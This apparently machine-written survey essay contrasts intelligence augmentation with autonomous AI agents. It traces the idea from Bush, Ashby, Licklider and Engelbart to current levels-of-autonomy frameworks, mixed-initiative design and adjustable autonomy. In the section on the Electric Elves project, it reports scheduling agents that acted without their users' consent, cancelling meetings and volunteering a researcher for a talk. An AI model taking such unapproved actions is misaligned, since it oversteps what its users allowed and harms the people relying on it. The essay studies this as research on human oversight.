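# Intelligence augmentation and human-AI teams as an alternative to autonomous AI

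## What augmentation means and how it differs from automation

Intelligence augmentation is the use of computers, now mainly artificial intelligence (AI), to extend what a person can think and do while that person still sets the goal and makes the important choices. In automation, a person hands a task to a machine, which carries it out without the person making the choices along the way. A radiologist is using augmentation if software outlines suspicious regions on a scan and she then studies it and writes the diagnosis herself. If the hospital lets the software read the scans and send out the results, it has automated the job.

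The contrast between augmentation and automation predates AI. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025), a paper on AI-supported reasoning, connects it with an older recognition that people and machines are better at different things, so designers have to decide which tasks to give to each. The contrast has become more pressing because AI companies now sell systems that take over whole projects. Some researchers consider this development dangerous and propose augmentation, which makes people more capable, as an alternative to building machines that act on their own.

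Augmentation is a real alternative to automation only if the two can be told apart, and common definitions blur the line between them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes augmentation as AI that enhances human capabilities rather than replacing them. The March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its Claude models, similarly defines augmentation as collaborative interaction in which the AI complements the user's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). Almost anything qualifies as augmentation when it is defined by its benefits. For example, a manager whose software plans and runs a marketing campaign overnight can do more than before, even though she made none of the decisions.

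Augmentation in this sense also does not require the person's own abilities to improve. In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) use the example of a calculator, which helps a person reach the right product without making her better at multiplication. She still chooses what to multiply and why. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a synthesis of a research workshop, draws a more relevant distinction between support that helps people through the difficulties of a task so that they solve it themselves and "end-to-end" support, which solves it for them.

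A human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on one task, however they divide the work, so the term is neutral between augmentation and automation. Experiments have mostly covered one kind of team, in which the AI advises the person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that in more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

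### Language models and AI agents

Most of the AI systems in this debate rest on language models. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nobody writes rules of grammar or chemistry into it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the model consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training, which produces a base model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

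A base model only continues text. If someone types in a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if the page were an exam paper. Developers therefore usually train the model further. They show it examples of the behaviour they want and reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The result is a post-trained model, which follows instructions, maintains a character such as a helpful assistant, or completes tasks. ChatGPT and its competitors combine post-trained models with a chat window, web access and other software.

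An agent, in the general sense, is anyone or anything that selects actions to achieve a goal, so people are agents. A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by adding tools, memory and a loop. Tools let it search the web, run code or send email. Memory keeps a record of earlier steps for it to consult. In the loop, the model writes the next action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes another action, until the task is complete.

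*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) centers its definition on the loop, in which a language model decides which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the work is under way. In one of its examples, a customer service agent retrieves a complaint, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply, checks the reply against a policy and sends it. An ordinary program could take the same five steps, but a programmer would have fixed the sequence beforehand.

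Definitions of "AI agent" vary widely. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects definitions that range from systems with planning, tools and memory to anything that interacts with the world while producing its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid this disagreement by grading systems on four separate dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. An autonomous AI agent is near the high end of the autonomy dimension. It receives a goal, then chooses and takes a long series of actions towards it with little human input.

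Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend rather than some other aim it picked up in training, matters a good deal for autonomous systems. An autonomous agent with slightly wrong aims acts on them, whereas a chatbot with the same aims gives bad advice that a person may ignore.

### Three tests for who is the agent

People and AI systems can both be agents, and three tests help determine which of them is the agent in a given piece of work.

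The goal test is about who sets the goal, including what counts as reaching it. The choice test is about who chooses among the alternatives along the way, because most goals can be reached by many routes, which differ in things the person cares about. The stopping test is about who can understand a step and stop it before it takes effect. Both abilities are necessary, and a person can have one without the other. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international report whose steering committee includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists interruptibility, legibility and human oversight as separate principles for AI agents. A person can have a stop button without knowing what the machine is about to do, or a clear log of a step that already took effect an hour ago.

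Suppose a researcher has to review the evidence on whether later school start times improve pupils' grades. Somebody must decide where to look, which studies are sound enough to include, how to interpret two large studies that disagree, and how strongly to word the conclusion. She could do the review in four ways.

| How she works | Who sets the goal | Who chooses on the way | Who can understand and stop a step |
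|---|---|---|---|
| She uses a search tool | The researcher | The researcher, from results that the tool ranks | The researcher: nothing enters the review unless she puts it there |
| She selects among passages the AI offers | The researcher | The researcher, from a menu that the AI writes | The researcher, if she reads each passage before using it |
| She approves a plan the AI then carries out | The researcher | The researcher for the plan, the AI for whatever the plan leaves open | The researcher before the start; afterwards only if the system shows its steps and waits |
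| She states the goal and receives the result | The researcher | The AI | Nobody, until the review is finished |

The goal column is the same in every row because people set the goals even under full automation. Saying that "humans set the goals" therefore does little to show that an arrangement is augmentation. The other two columns distinguish augmentation from automation.

They also show that the machine has some influence from the start. The researcher will probably never see a study that the search tool ranks on the ninth page of results. When she selects among passages, the choice is hers, but if every passage the tool offers plays down the one study that found no effect, she may never think to give that study more weight. She can avoid this by writing the passage herself, an option worth keeping in any tool of this kind.

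The approved plan is harder to classify. It might limit the review to studies with a control group, but the AI might then find a study that compares the same schools before and after they changed their timetable. The AI has to decide whether that study qualifies, and a few such decisions can determine what the review concludes. If the researcher only states the goal, the AI makes all of these decisions. She can still discard the finished review before it affects anything, but this safeguard doesn't work when individual steps have effects of their own. For example, an agent that emails researchers to ask for data missing from their studies will have sent those emails before she sees anything.

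People divide the same work with AI in different ways. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of the Economic Index, compared conversations in its chat products with sessions in Claude Code, its agent for programming and other computer work. For blog posts and articles, the median chat conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. Across all conversations, a classifier rated the AI's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a scale from 1 to 5, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. A gap remained when both products ran on the same class of model. These are a company's own figures, and a model made the ratings, but they fit the analysis above that augmentation is a property of how people and AI divide the work, and that the same model can be used for augmentation or automation.

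### Two hard cases

If the AI sends the researcher a four-page plan and she clicks "approve" without opening it, she has formally made the decision. An approval is a choice if she would have responded differently to a worse plan, but she would have approved this one whatever it contained. No part of the plan therefore reflects her choice, and she does not understand the steps she had the power to stop. She still meets only the goal test.

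Experimenters can test whether people review an AI's requests carefully by inserting a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers used a version of the agent that asks permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. These figures may overstate the problem, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Still, the figures would have to be far off to be consistent with careful review. Researchers use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's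 output without adequate checking.

In ordinary use, according to the same source, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. The approval rate means little by itself, since most requests are probably for harmless commands. The rejection rate is encouraging because it suggests that people who receive a whole plan exercise a choice at least some of the time.

The other hard case is a small automatic correction that nobody notices. Suppose the researcher's writing software turns "teh" into "the". The software makes the change without giving her a chance to stop it, but it makes little sense to call her less of an author, because she would have made the same change herself. If the same feature turns "may improve grades" into "improves grades" because the shorter phrase reads better, it alters the finding of her review. Only the second correction affects what she was trying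 to do, but because she notices neither, she can't make that distinction herself. The software's designer has already made it for her.

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), which ranks arrangements by who holds decision-making authority, includes a level at which one party makes decisions without involving the other and may not tell it about them. The paper warns that AI will make decisions at that level in which people should have had some involvement. The definition of augmentation therefore depends heavily on what counts as "the choices that matter". If the decisions left to a machine really are minor, it can make any number of them and the work remains the person's own.

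### A matter of degree, and of steps

The *Task Tensor* paper treats augmentation and automation as converses, with many gradations between them. Designers have long used numbered scales of automation to describe such gradations. A single scale works well enough for one decision, but a job contains many decisions, which may be automated to different degrees.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the best data on this. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (the aim, the approach and what counts as finished) and execution (the files, code and commands), and attributed each one to the user or the AI. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, so a typical session leans toward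 augmentation in planning and automation in execution. These averages probably overstate the human share of decisions across all agent use, because the data exclude sessions that run without a person taking part.

The AI generally does more between instructions when it makes more of the decisions. In the same data, it took about eight actions per turn when the user kept more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when the AI made more than 80% of the planning decisions. But a long chain of actions can also occur under close human direction. A typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about twelve, and the classifier recognised experts partly by how precisely they framed their directions. People can also change how they exercise control as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in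 Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of another Anthropic study, experienced users approve fewer single steps but interrupt more often. A person who watches and interrupts can satisfy the stopping test as well as one who approves each step, as long as she catches the step in time.

### What the strategy has to show

Anyone who proposes augmentation as an alternative to autonomous AI has four questions to answer. The first is whether the team performs well. A person with an AI system may do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, in which case including the person makes the result worse. Researchers call a team's advantage over its better member synergy, and it can be negative. The second is whether the person is really deciding, or is approving plans unread and choosing from options that leave out what she would have wanted. The third is whether augmentation is safer. Proponents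 hold that danger comes chiefly from machines that pursue their own goals, and that people who keep the goals and choices to themselves avoid building such machines. The fourth is whether augmentation can last. As AI systems get faster and more capable, each human decision takes up a larger share of the time and cost of a job, and people who rely on the machine may lose the unaided skill that made their judgment valuable.

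## How the idea of amplifying human thought developed

People have proposed using machines to amplify human thought since the 1940s, but they have disagreed about whether the machine would amplify a person's memory, ability to choose among possibilities, time for thinking, or whole way of working. The answer affects how much is left for the person to decide.

### Bush: memory

Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, coordinated the work of some six thousand scientists during the Second World War. As the war ended, Bush (1945) asked them in *As We May Think* to turn to a problem they had created by publishing far more than anyone could find or use. His example was Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which the world lost for a generation because Mendel's paper did not reach the few people able to build on it.

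Bush called the main step in using a record "selection", meaning finding the right item, and he blamed its difficulty on indexes. A library keeps a book in one place, under a letter or a number. The reader works down to it from class to subclass, then has to go back to the top to look for the next one. In memory, by contrast, one thought brings up another that the person associates with it.

Bush's remedy was the memex, an imaginary desk that holds its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm and projects them onto screens. The owner brings up two items side by side and taps a key to join them permanently, so that he can later call up either one from the other. A chain of joined items is a trail, and the same item can belong to any number of trails. Bush imagined an owner who wonders why the short Turkish bow did better than the English longbow in the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia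 article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, and adds a page of his own analysis. Years later, while discussing with a friend how people resist innovations, he calls up the trail, photographs it and gives the friend the copy for his own memex.

The owner decides which items belong together, and the machine preserves his decisions. But Bush also expected encyclopedias with ready-made trails, and a new profession of building trails for others. Someone who follows a ready-made trail relies on another person's idea of what is relevant, much as a researcher relies on a search tool's ranking.

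Bush saw no mechanical substitute for "mature thought." But he considered much other thinking repetitive, including formal logic, because a machine could take a set of premises and produce one valid conclusion after another. The mathematician would still use intuitive judgment to decide which manipulations to carry out.

### Ashby: selection

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought that machines could take over much of the judgment as well. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) starts from the view that solving a problem always means selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. A child who doodles symbols at random will eventually write a correct equation, along with a huge number of false ones. Once she has learned some mathematics, she stops writing the false ones. If intelligence is this kind of selection, then a machine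 that selects can amplify it.

Ashby argued that a machine built to make selections can exceed its designer, even though it selects only what he built it to select, because a small selection can set off a larger one. He compared this to a man shoveling coal into a furnace. The man's muscles could never turn a factory's wheels, but his small effort keeps the whole factory running by releasing the much larger energy in the coal. Suppose someone needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection from two options, which is one bit of information. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

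Ashby wanted to apply this to whole societies. People would specify, for example, fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A machine coupled to the economy would then make random changes until all three conditions held. His Homeostat, a device made of four interacting units, already worked like this on a small scale. When somebody scrambled its connections, it tried settings from a collection of about 300,000 random combinations until its four needles were steady at the centre again.

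Blind search takes too long on large problems. A problem with n parts and k options for each part has kⁿ combinations, so a thousand parts with a hundred options each give 100¹⁰⁰⁰, too many for any machine to try. If the machine can solve each part separately, it needs at most k × n trials, or 100,000, which take little more than a day at one per second. Ashby believed that social and economic problems can often be divided this way, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. He also suggested searching in a model of the economy, where trials are faster.

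This intelligence amplifier is a form of automation, despite its name. People set the goal, and the machine makes every choice after that "without further reference to the designer". Many societies could satisfy the three conditions, including one with forced labour and a permanent curfew. Anyone who uses such a machine therefore needs to think of everything that matters beforehand, which is an early form of the alignment problem.

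### Licklider: time to think

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted people and computers to work together much more closely. In the spring and summer of 1957, he recorded how he spent the hours he regarded as work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. At one point he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures. Once the figures were comparable, he saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

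He recorded only his own work, and he acknowledged that the sample was inadequate. His more important observation, which doesn't depend on the exact figure, was that he had been choosing what to work on, to an embarrassing extent, by whether the clerical work was feasible. If a machine did all the preparation instantly, 100 hours of work would take 15, and he could also take up questions he had been avoiding.

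Licklider proposed that people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, define the criteria, judge the results and handle improbable situations for which the computer has no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them, run simulations, convert data and draw graphs. It would also play a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern recognition.

Licklider wanted all this to happen in a rapid exchange. In 1960 a user normally had to specify a problem completely, hand it over and come back later for a printout, but many problems are hard to specify before starting on them. A computer that responded to each rough attempt could expose a flaw in the reasoning while the person was still working out what to ask. Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that engineers had meant to automate fully, where people did whatever had proved too hard to automate and, he wrote,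 were there more to help the system than to get help from it.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions eventually. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance until 1980 or later, which left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, but those years should be the most creative in history. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has pointed out that, in hindsight, the rapid progress Licklider cited was not what it seemed (Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*), and the interim has outlasted 1980 by decades. However, Licklider argued for the partnership on the basis of what it would achieve, which gives no reason to keep it once machines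 achieve more alone.

### Engelbart: the whole system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later developed the computer mouse, thought the computer was only one part of what needed improving. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), he regarded any educated adult as already heavily augmented. Besides inborn abilities, such a person uses artifacts, such as pencils and computers; language, including the concepts and symbols she thinks with; methodology, or procedures for tackling problems; and the training needed to use the other three. He called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

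Nielsen (2015) used multiplication as a simple example in a set of slides on Engelbart's report. Most people struggle to work out 427 × 784 in their heads but find it easy with pencil and paper. Pencil and paper would be useless, though, to someone who had never learned written numerals and a procedure for long multiplication, so the ability belongs to the combination of the person, the tools and the learned method.

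Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system because a change in one part alters what the other parts can do. He imagined a typewriter with a reading stylus that the user runs over a line from an old draft to have the machine type a copy. At first this only saves retyping, but most of the machine's value comes from changes in how the user works, which typing speed doesn't measure. A writer who can easily rearrange drafts can put thoughts down in any order and sort them out afterwards. She can then manage more complicated arguments, and it becomes worthwhile to keep files of material to draw on.

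Engelbart and his colleagues also tried making a tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, their letters grew when they hurried, and writing the passage twice tired the arm. Engelbart argued that if people had never had a handier tool, they would have organised commerce and government differently, calculated less and experimented less with ideas that need a long written argument. The experiment showed only the effect on handwriting. He inferred the effect on thought from a hypothesis he had assumed for the sake of discussion. Licklider's record gives that inference some support, since the labour of calculating and plotting had influenced which questions Licklider took up.

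Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" because he did not intend to make people themselves more intelligent. He later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. The person still has a special role in that system, because its work on a problem develops her understanding until she can make the key decision. Engelbart's example is an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk shows him the site from any angle and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about the window, whereas Ashby's machine would have kept changing the building until it met the specification.

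### Kay, Matuschak and Nielsen: a medium for thinking

Engelbart wrote mainly about professionals. Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wanted a computer that children could own too. In a remark that opens *Notes on the Dynabook*, the computer designer Wesley Clark said that people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960 knew the computer as a huge machine in a sealed room, "not as a tool, but as a demigod". In *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages*, Kay (1972) instead described a portable "DynaBook" on which a girl called Beth edits a poem she is writing.

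Kay thought even "tool" was too narrow a word and called the DynaBook a personal medium. He expected people to use it largely as they use paper and notebooks, to communicate with themselves. In *Personal Dynamic Media*, Kay and Goldberg (1977) wanted everyone to be able to own a notebook-sized DynaBook that would handle virtually all their information needs. Laptops and phones have since made such devices common.

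It is less clear that these devices have changed how people think. In their 2019 essay *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, Matuschak and Nielsen found it hard not to be disappointed, because computers had been much less transformative than language and writing. They wanted tools that let people have kinds of thought that were previously impossible. Bernstein replied that language was the wrong standard, one that not even Engelbart had claimed. He argued that an invention that powerful would carry people past the point where they could expect to like the result.

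The essay's own example, the mnemonic medium, is more modest. It is a text with a built-in memory system. People who read *Quantum Country*, an introduction to quantum computing, regularly come to short questions about what they have just read. The same questions reappear over the following weeks and months, with a longer gap each time the reader remembers the answer. This technique, called spaced repetition, helps readers retain the material, and those who still remember the basic terms can follow a later chapter that would otherwise be too hard. The mnemonic medium is meant to improve what readers can do without it, unlike the calculator in Erler and Müller's example, which does not make its user better at multiplication.

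Matuschak and Nielsen attributed the shortage of such tools partly to economics. Developing a new kind of interface takes a lot of expensive experimentation, but once it is on sale, competitors can see how it works and copy it. The copying benefits society at the expense of the company that paid for the research, so companies invest too little. In economists' terms, these tools are public goods. Copying and pasting text, which Engelbart's imaginary typewriter would have made possible, is now in every word processor, and no company can charge for the idea. Bush had identified a different economic obstacle in 1945. Manufacturers mass-produced adding machines because businesses wanted them, but machines for advanced analysis had too few buyers.

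### What language models changed

Apart from Ashby, these authors mostly wanted machines to store, find, rearrange or display what people had produced, or to calculate what people told them to. A language model can take a rough description and produce candidate thoughts, such as a hypothesis, an objection to it or five ways to open a paragraph. In a 2017 essay, Nielsen and Shan Carter had already explored how AI might give people new things to think with.

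*Curriculum for Tools for Thought* (Crichton, 2026), a paper about an undergraduate course, gives a small example of the difference. A Google search for "tools for thought" brings up a book, a Microsoft page and several essays, and the student picks among them. Asked the same question, ChatGPT makes the first choice for her by telling her what to read first, though she can ignore the advice.

This upsets Licklider's division of labour, in which people supplied the hypotheses. People can now get dozens of hypotheses from the machine, and they contribute mainly by setting the goal and judging the results. Ashby would have said they had kept the difficult part, since he thought that "nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas". But the ideas he had in mind came from random noise, and most random equations are obviously wrong. Training has made a language model's suggestions plausible,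 so the bad ones are harder to spot. The person may also be selecting less than she thinks. If she picks one of four passages, she makes a two-bit choice by Ashby's measure, after the model has narrowed all the passages it could have written down to those four.

Researchers who work on tools for thought now worry about how such help affects the people who use it. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, the 2025 workshop synthesis that contrasted help with a task and "end-to-end" support, treats protecting people's thinking as a goal alongside augmenting it. Engelbart's idea that the system should develop a person's understanding until she can make the key decision suggests a way to tell the two kinds of support apart. A student of quantum computing who asks a model for every answer may not get better at judging the answers. If the model instead writes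 questions for her to answer herself, like those in *Quantum Country*, she has a better chance of noticing when the model is wrong.

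## Dividing initiative and authority between person and machine

In Engelbart's example, a computer works out when a window will reflect the sun onto the road, and the architect decides what to do about it. When a system carries out a whole project, hundreds of such decisions come up. The system's designers have to decide which ones the person makes and when the machine should stop to ask her. Engineers worked on this problem for remote-controlled machines long before language models existed.

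### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways of controlling unmanned undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths where the work became too dangerous, and nobody could build a robot that did it alone. The practical solution was an operator at the surface who directed a computer that could handle short stretches of the work. Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possible divisions of labour on a scale of ten levels. In the wording that later researchers mostly use, the computer:

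1. gives no help, so the person does everything
2. lists all the options
3. narrows them down to a few
4. recommends one
5. carries out its recommendation if the person approves
6. carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time
7. carries it out and then informs the person
8. informs her only if she asks
9. informs her only if its own rules call for it
10. makes and carries out every decision without involving her

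At level 5 the machine waits for the operator to answer before it acts, but at level 6 it goes ahead if she doesn't respond. From level 7 on, she can't stop an action before it takes effect, so these levels fail the stopping test.

The scale combines several questions in one number. Levels 2 to 4 concern the options a person sees, while levels 7 to 9 concern what the person is told afterwards. The scale also implies that more automation always means less human control, but anti-lock brakes take over part of the braking and so let a driver keep steering in a hard stop. In 2000 Sheridan himself expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

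*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One program might search for studies of school start times, discard the weak ones and leave the researcher to write the conclusion. Another might show her every study, then format and submit the review she has written. Both automate about half the job, but only the first limits the evidence she can use.

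*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that it mattered which stage of a task was automated. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task in which monitoring, generating options, choosing and acting were divided between person and computer in various ways. People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This is one small study in a simulator, but it raises a problem for augmentation, because a person who keeps every choice and hands over only the execution may still be badly placed to step in.

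The four stages describe how a single action comes about, but not who decided that there should be a task. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) addresses this by separating the authority to carry out a task from the authority to break it into parts, to start it, and to change the terms of the collaboration. Two coding agents could be equally free in how they fix a bug, even if one works only on bugs that people assign to it and the other opens new tasks for itself.

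### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. It names each of five levels after what is left for the user to do.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request, or suggests help and waits | Plans and directs all the work |
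| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and takes over any task |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies what is missing, approves or rejects |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can shut everything down |

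Developers can choose among these levels without changing the model. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. Feng and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that agents inevitably become more autonomous as they improve. They are right that developers can limit a capable agent's autonomy, but developers may find it more profitable not to.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), written for organisations that build their own agents, already uses the scale's five roles and requires stricter controls at the higher levels. But the role alone is a poor guide to risk. An agent that has only a calculator can do little harm even if it runs unsupervised all day. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

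The labels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an older one based on the AI's role, in which a "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it. On the newer scale, the consultant is the user, and the AI leads the work. A more serious problem for augmentation is that Feng and colleagues count any person or AI system that requests an agent's services as its user. An agent could therefore be at the lowest level of autonomy while taking orders at every step from an operator that is another AI.

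### When to act, ask or wait

A scale can describe how much authority a machine has, but the machine also needs a rule for what to do at a given moment. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed one. At the time, some researchers wanted software that watched users and acted for them, while others wanted better tools for users to operate directly. Horvitz combined the two in a mixed-initiative design, in which either the person or the machine may take the next step.

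His test program, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

Horvitz's rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then

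EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

and the formulas for asking and waiting have the same form. Suppose that acting is worth 1 if she wants the appointment and 0 if she doesn't. Waiting is worth 1 if she doesn't want it and 0.4 if she does, because she can still open the calendar herself. Asking is worth 0.9 if she wants the appointment, since the question costs her a moment, and 0.7 if she doesn't, since it interrupts her for nothing. The three expected utilities are then:

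- act: p
- wait: 0.4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p
- ask: 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p

If the machine can't ask, it should act when p > 1 − 0.6p, or p > 0.625. If it can ask, it should wait when p is below 0.375, ask when p is between 0.375 and 0.875, and act when p is above 0.875.

| p | Act | Wait | Ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.74 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Ask |
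| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.88 | Act |

The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else, a needless question might be worth only 0.3, and the range of probabilities in which the machine should ask narrows to about 0.58 to 0.75. If she is in a hurry, missing an appointment she wanted is worse, so the machine should act at a lower probability.

Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less disruptive. When LookOut could not identify a day and time, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. It waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because people needed more time with them before they were ready for help. Users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz studied the timing with several users but reported no test of whether people got more done with LookOut than without it. Even so, Mutlu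 presents the approach as the foundational framework in a 2026 university lecture on proactive systems.

### When nobody answers

If a user ignored LookOut's question, the program displayed an apology and disappeared. That was a safe default because at worst she had to enter an appointment herself. It is less safe when other people are waiting for the decision, as they often are.

Adjustable autonomy is a design in which the machine's freedom to act without asking can change during the work. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* distinguishes designs that give the authority to change it to the person, to the computer, or to both, in which case each suggests changes for the other to approve. For machines with this authority, researchers had tried handing a decision to the person when the machine was uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the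 machine lacked the necessary ability. They had also used Horvitz's comparison of expected utilities.

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) identified what these rules omit by using a system called Electric Elves. From June to December 2000, about ten members of their research group at the University of Southern California each had a software agent, named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for talks, ordered lunch and tracked the user's location.

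At first, each Friday agent learned from its user's answers what to do and when to ask. If the user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which the agent acted on its own. One agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't answered in time. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Friday also cancelled a meeting with the division director after generalising too far from its training examples, and postponed another meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

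The time limit failed because Friday had asked in the first place for lack of a good answer, and five minutes of silence gave it no better one. Scerri and colleagues replaced the single hand-over with a planned sequence. Friday could ask, postpone the meeting to buy time, ask again, and act alone only as a last resort. For the simplest sequence, in which the agent asks the user and takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is

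EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_user(t) − W(t)]dt + (1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t)dt)[Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or the agent, and W is the loss from keeping everyone waiting. The first term covers cases where the user answers in time, and the second covers cases where she doesn't.

Suppose that the user's decision is worth 10, Friday's guess is worth 2, and the user answers within five minutes half the time. Ignoring any loss from waiting, asking once and guessing if she doesn't answer is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If she doesn't answer, Friday could instead postpone the meeting, which subtracts 1 but gives an 80% chance of getting her answer. Asking, then postponing, and guessing only if she still hasn't answered is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 1) = 8.7.

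The new version planned such sequences with a Markov decision process, a method for finding the best action in each situation when the results are uncertain. The researchers also ruled out postponing a meeting four or more times. Users could add their own absolute rules. Some users prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime or required it to ask them in certain situations.

The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without a human decision. The agents also held auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. Five of seven were settled automatically, and people stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the earlier disasters. They evaluated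 their own system on their own group, without a comparison group, so the results are better evidence that the old rule was bad than that the new one was close to optimal.

Some users also started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location on a web page. A later retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), reports that the project began as a study of how software agents coordinate with one another, and that adjustable autonomy, privacy and office social norms emerged unexpectedly as problems.

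### Planning jointly and approving

With a language-model agent, the person and the machine can discuss the whole plan before the work starts. Feng and colleagues work through one request at all five levels, keeping the model and tools the same. The user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan that she edits directly. She gives it the reports to read and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis for herself. She and the agent both add their findings to a shared document. If an article is behind a paywall, the agent tells her and she decides whether to skip it. If the agent starts inventing references, she takes over. When she is a consultant, she can ask the agent to put off the statistics until she has seen its research questions, and it rewrites the plan. She can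 pause it and have it repeat a step, but she can't edit its output.

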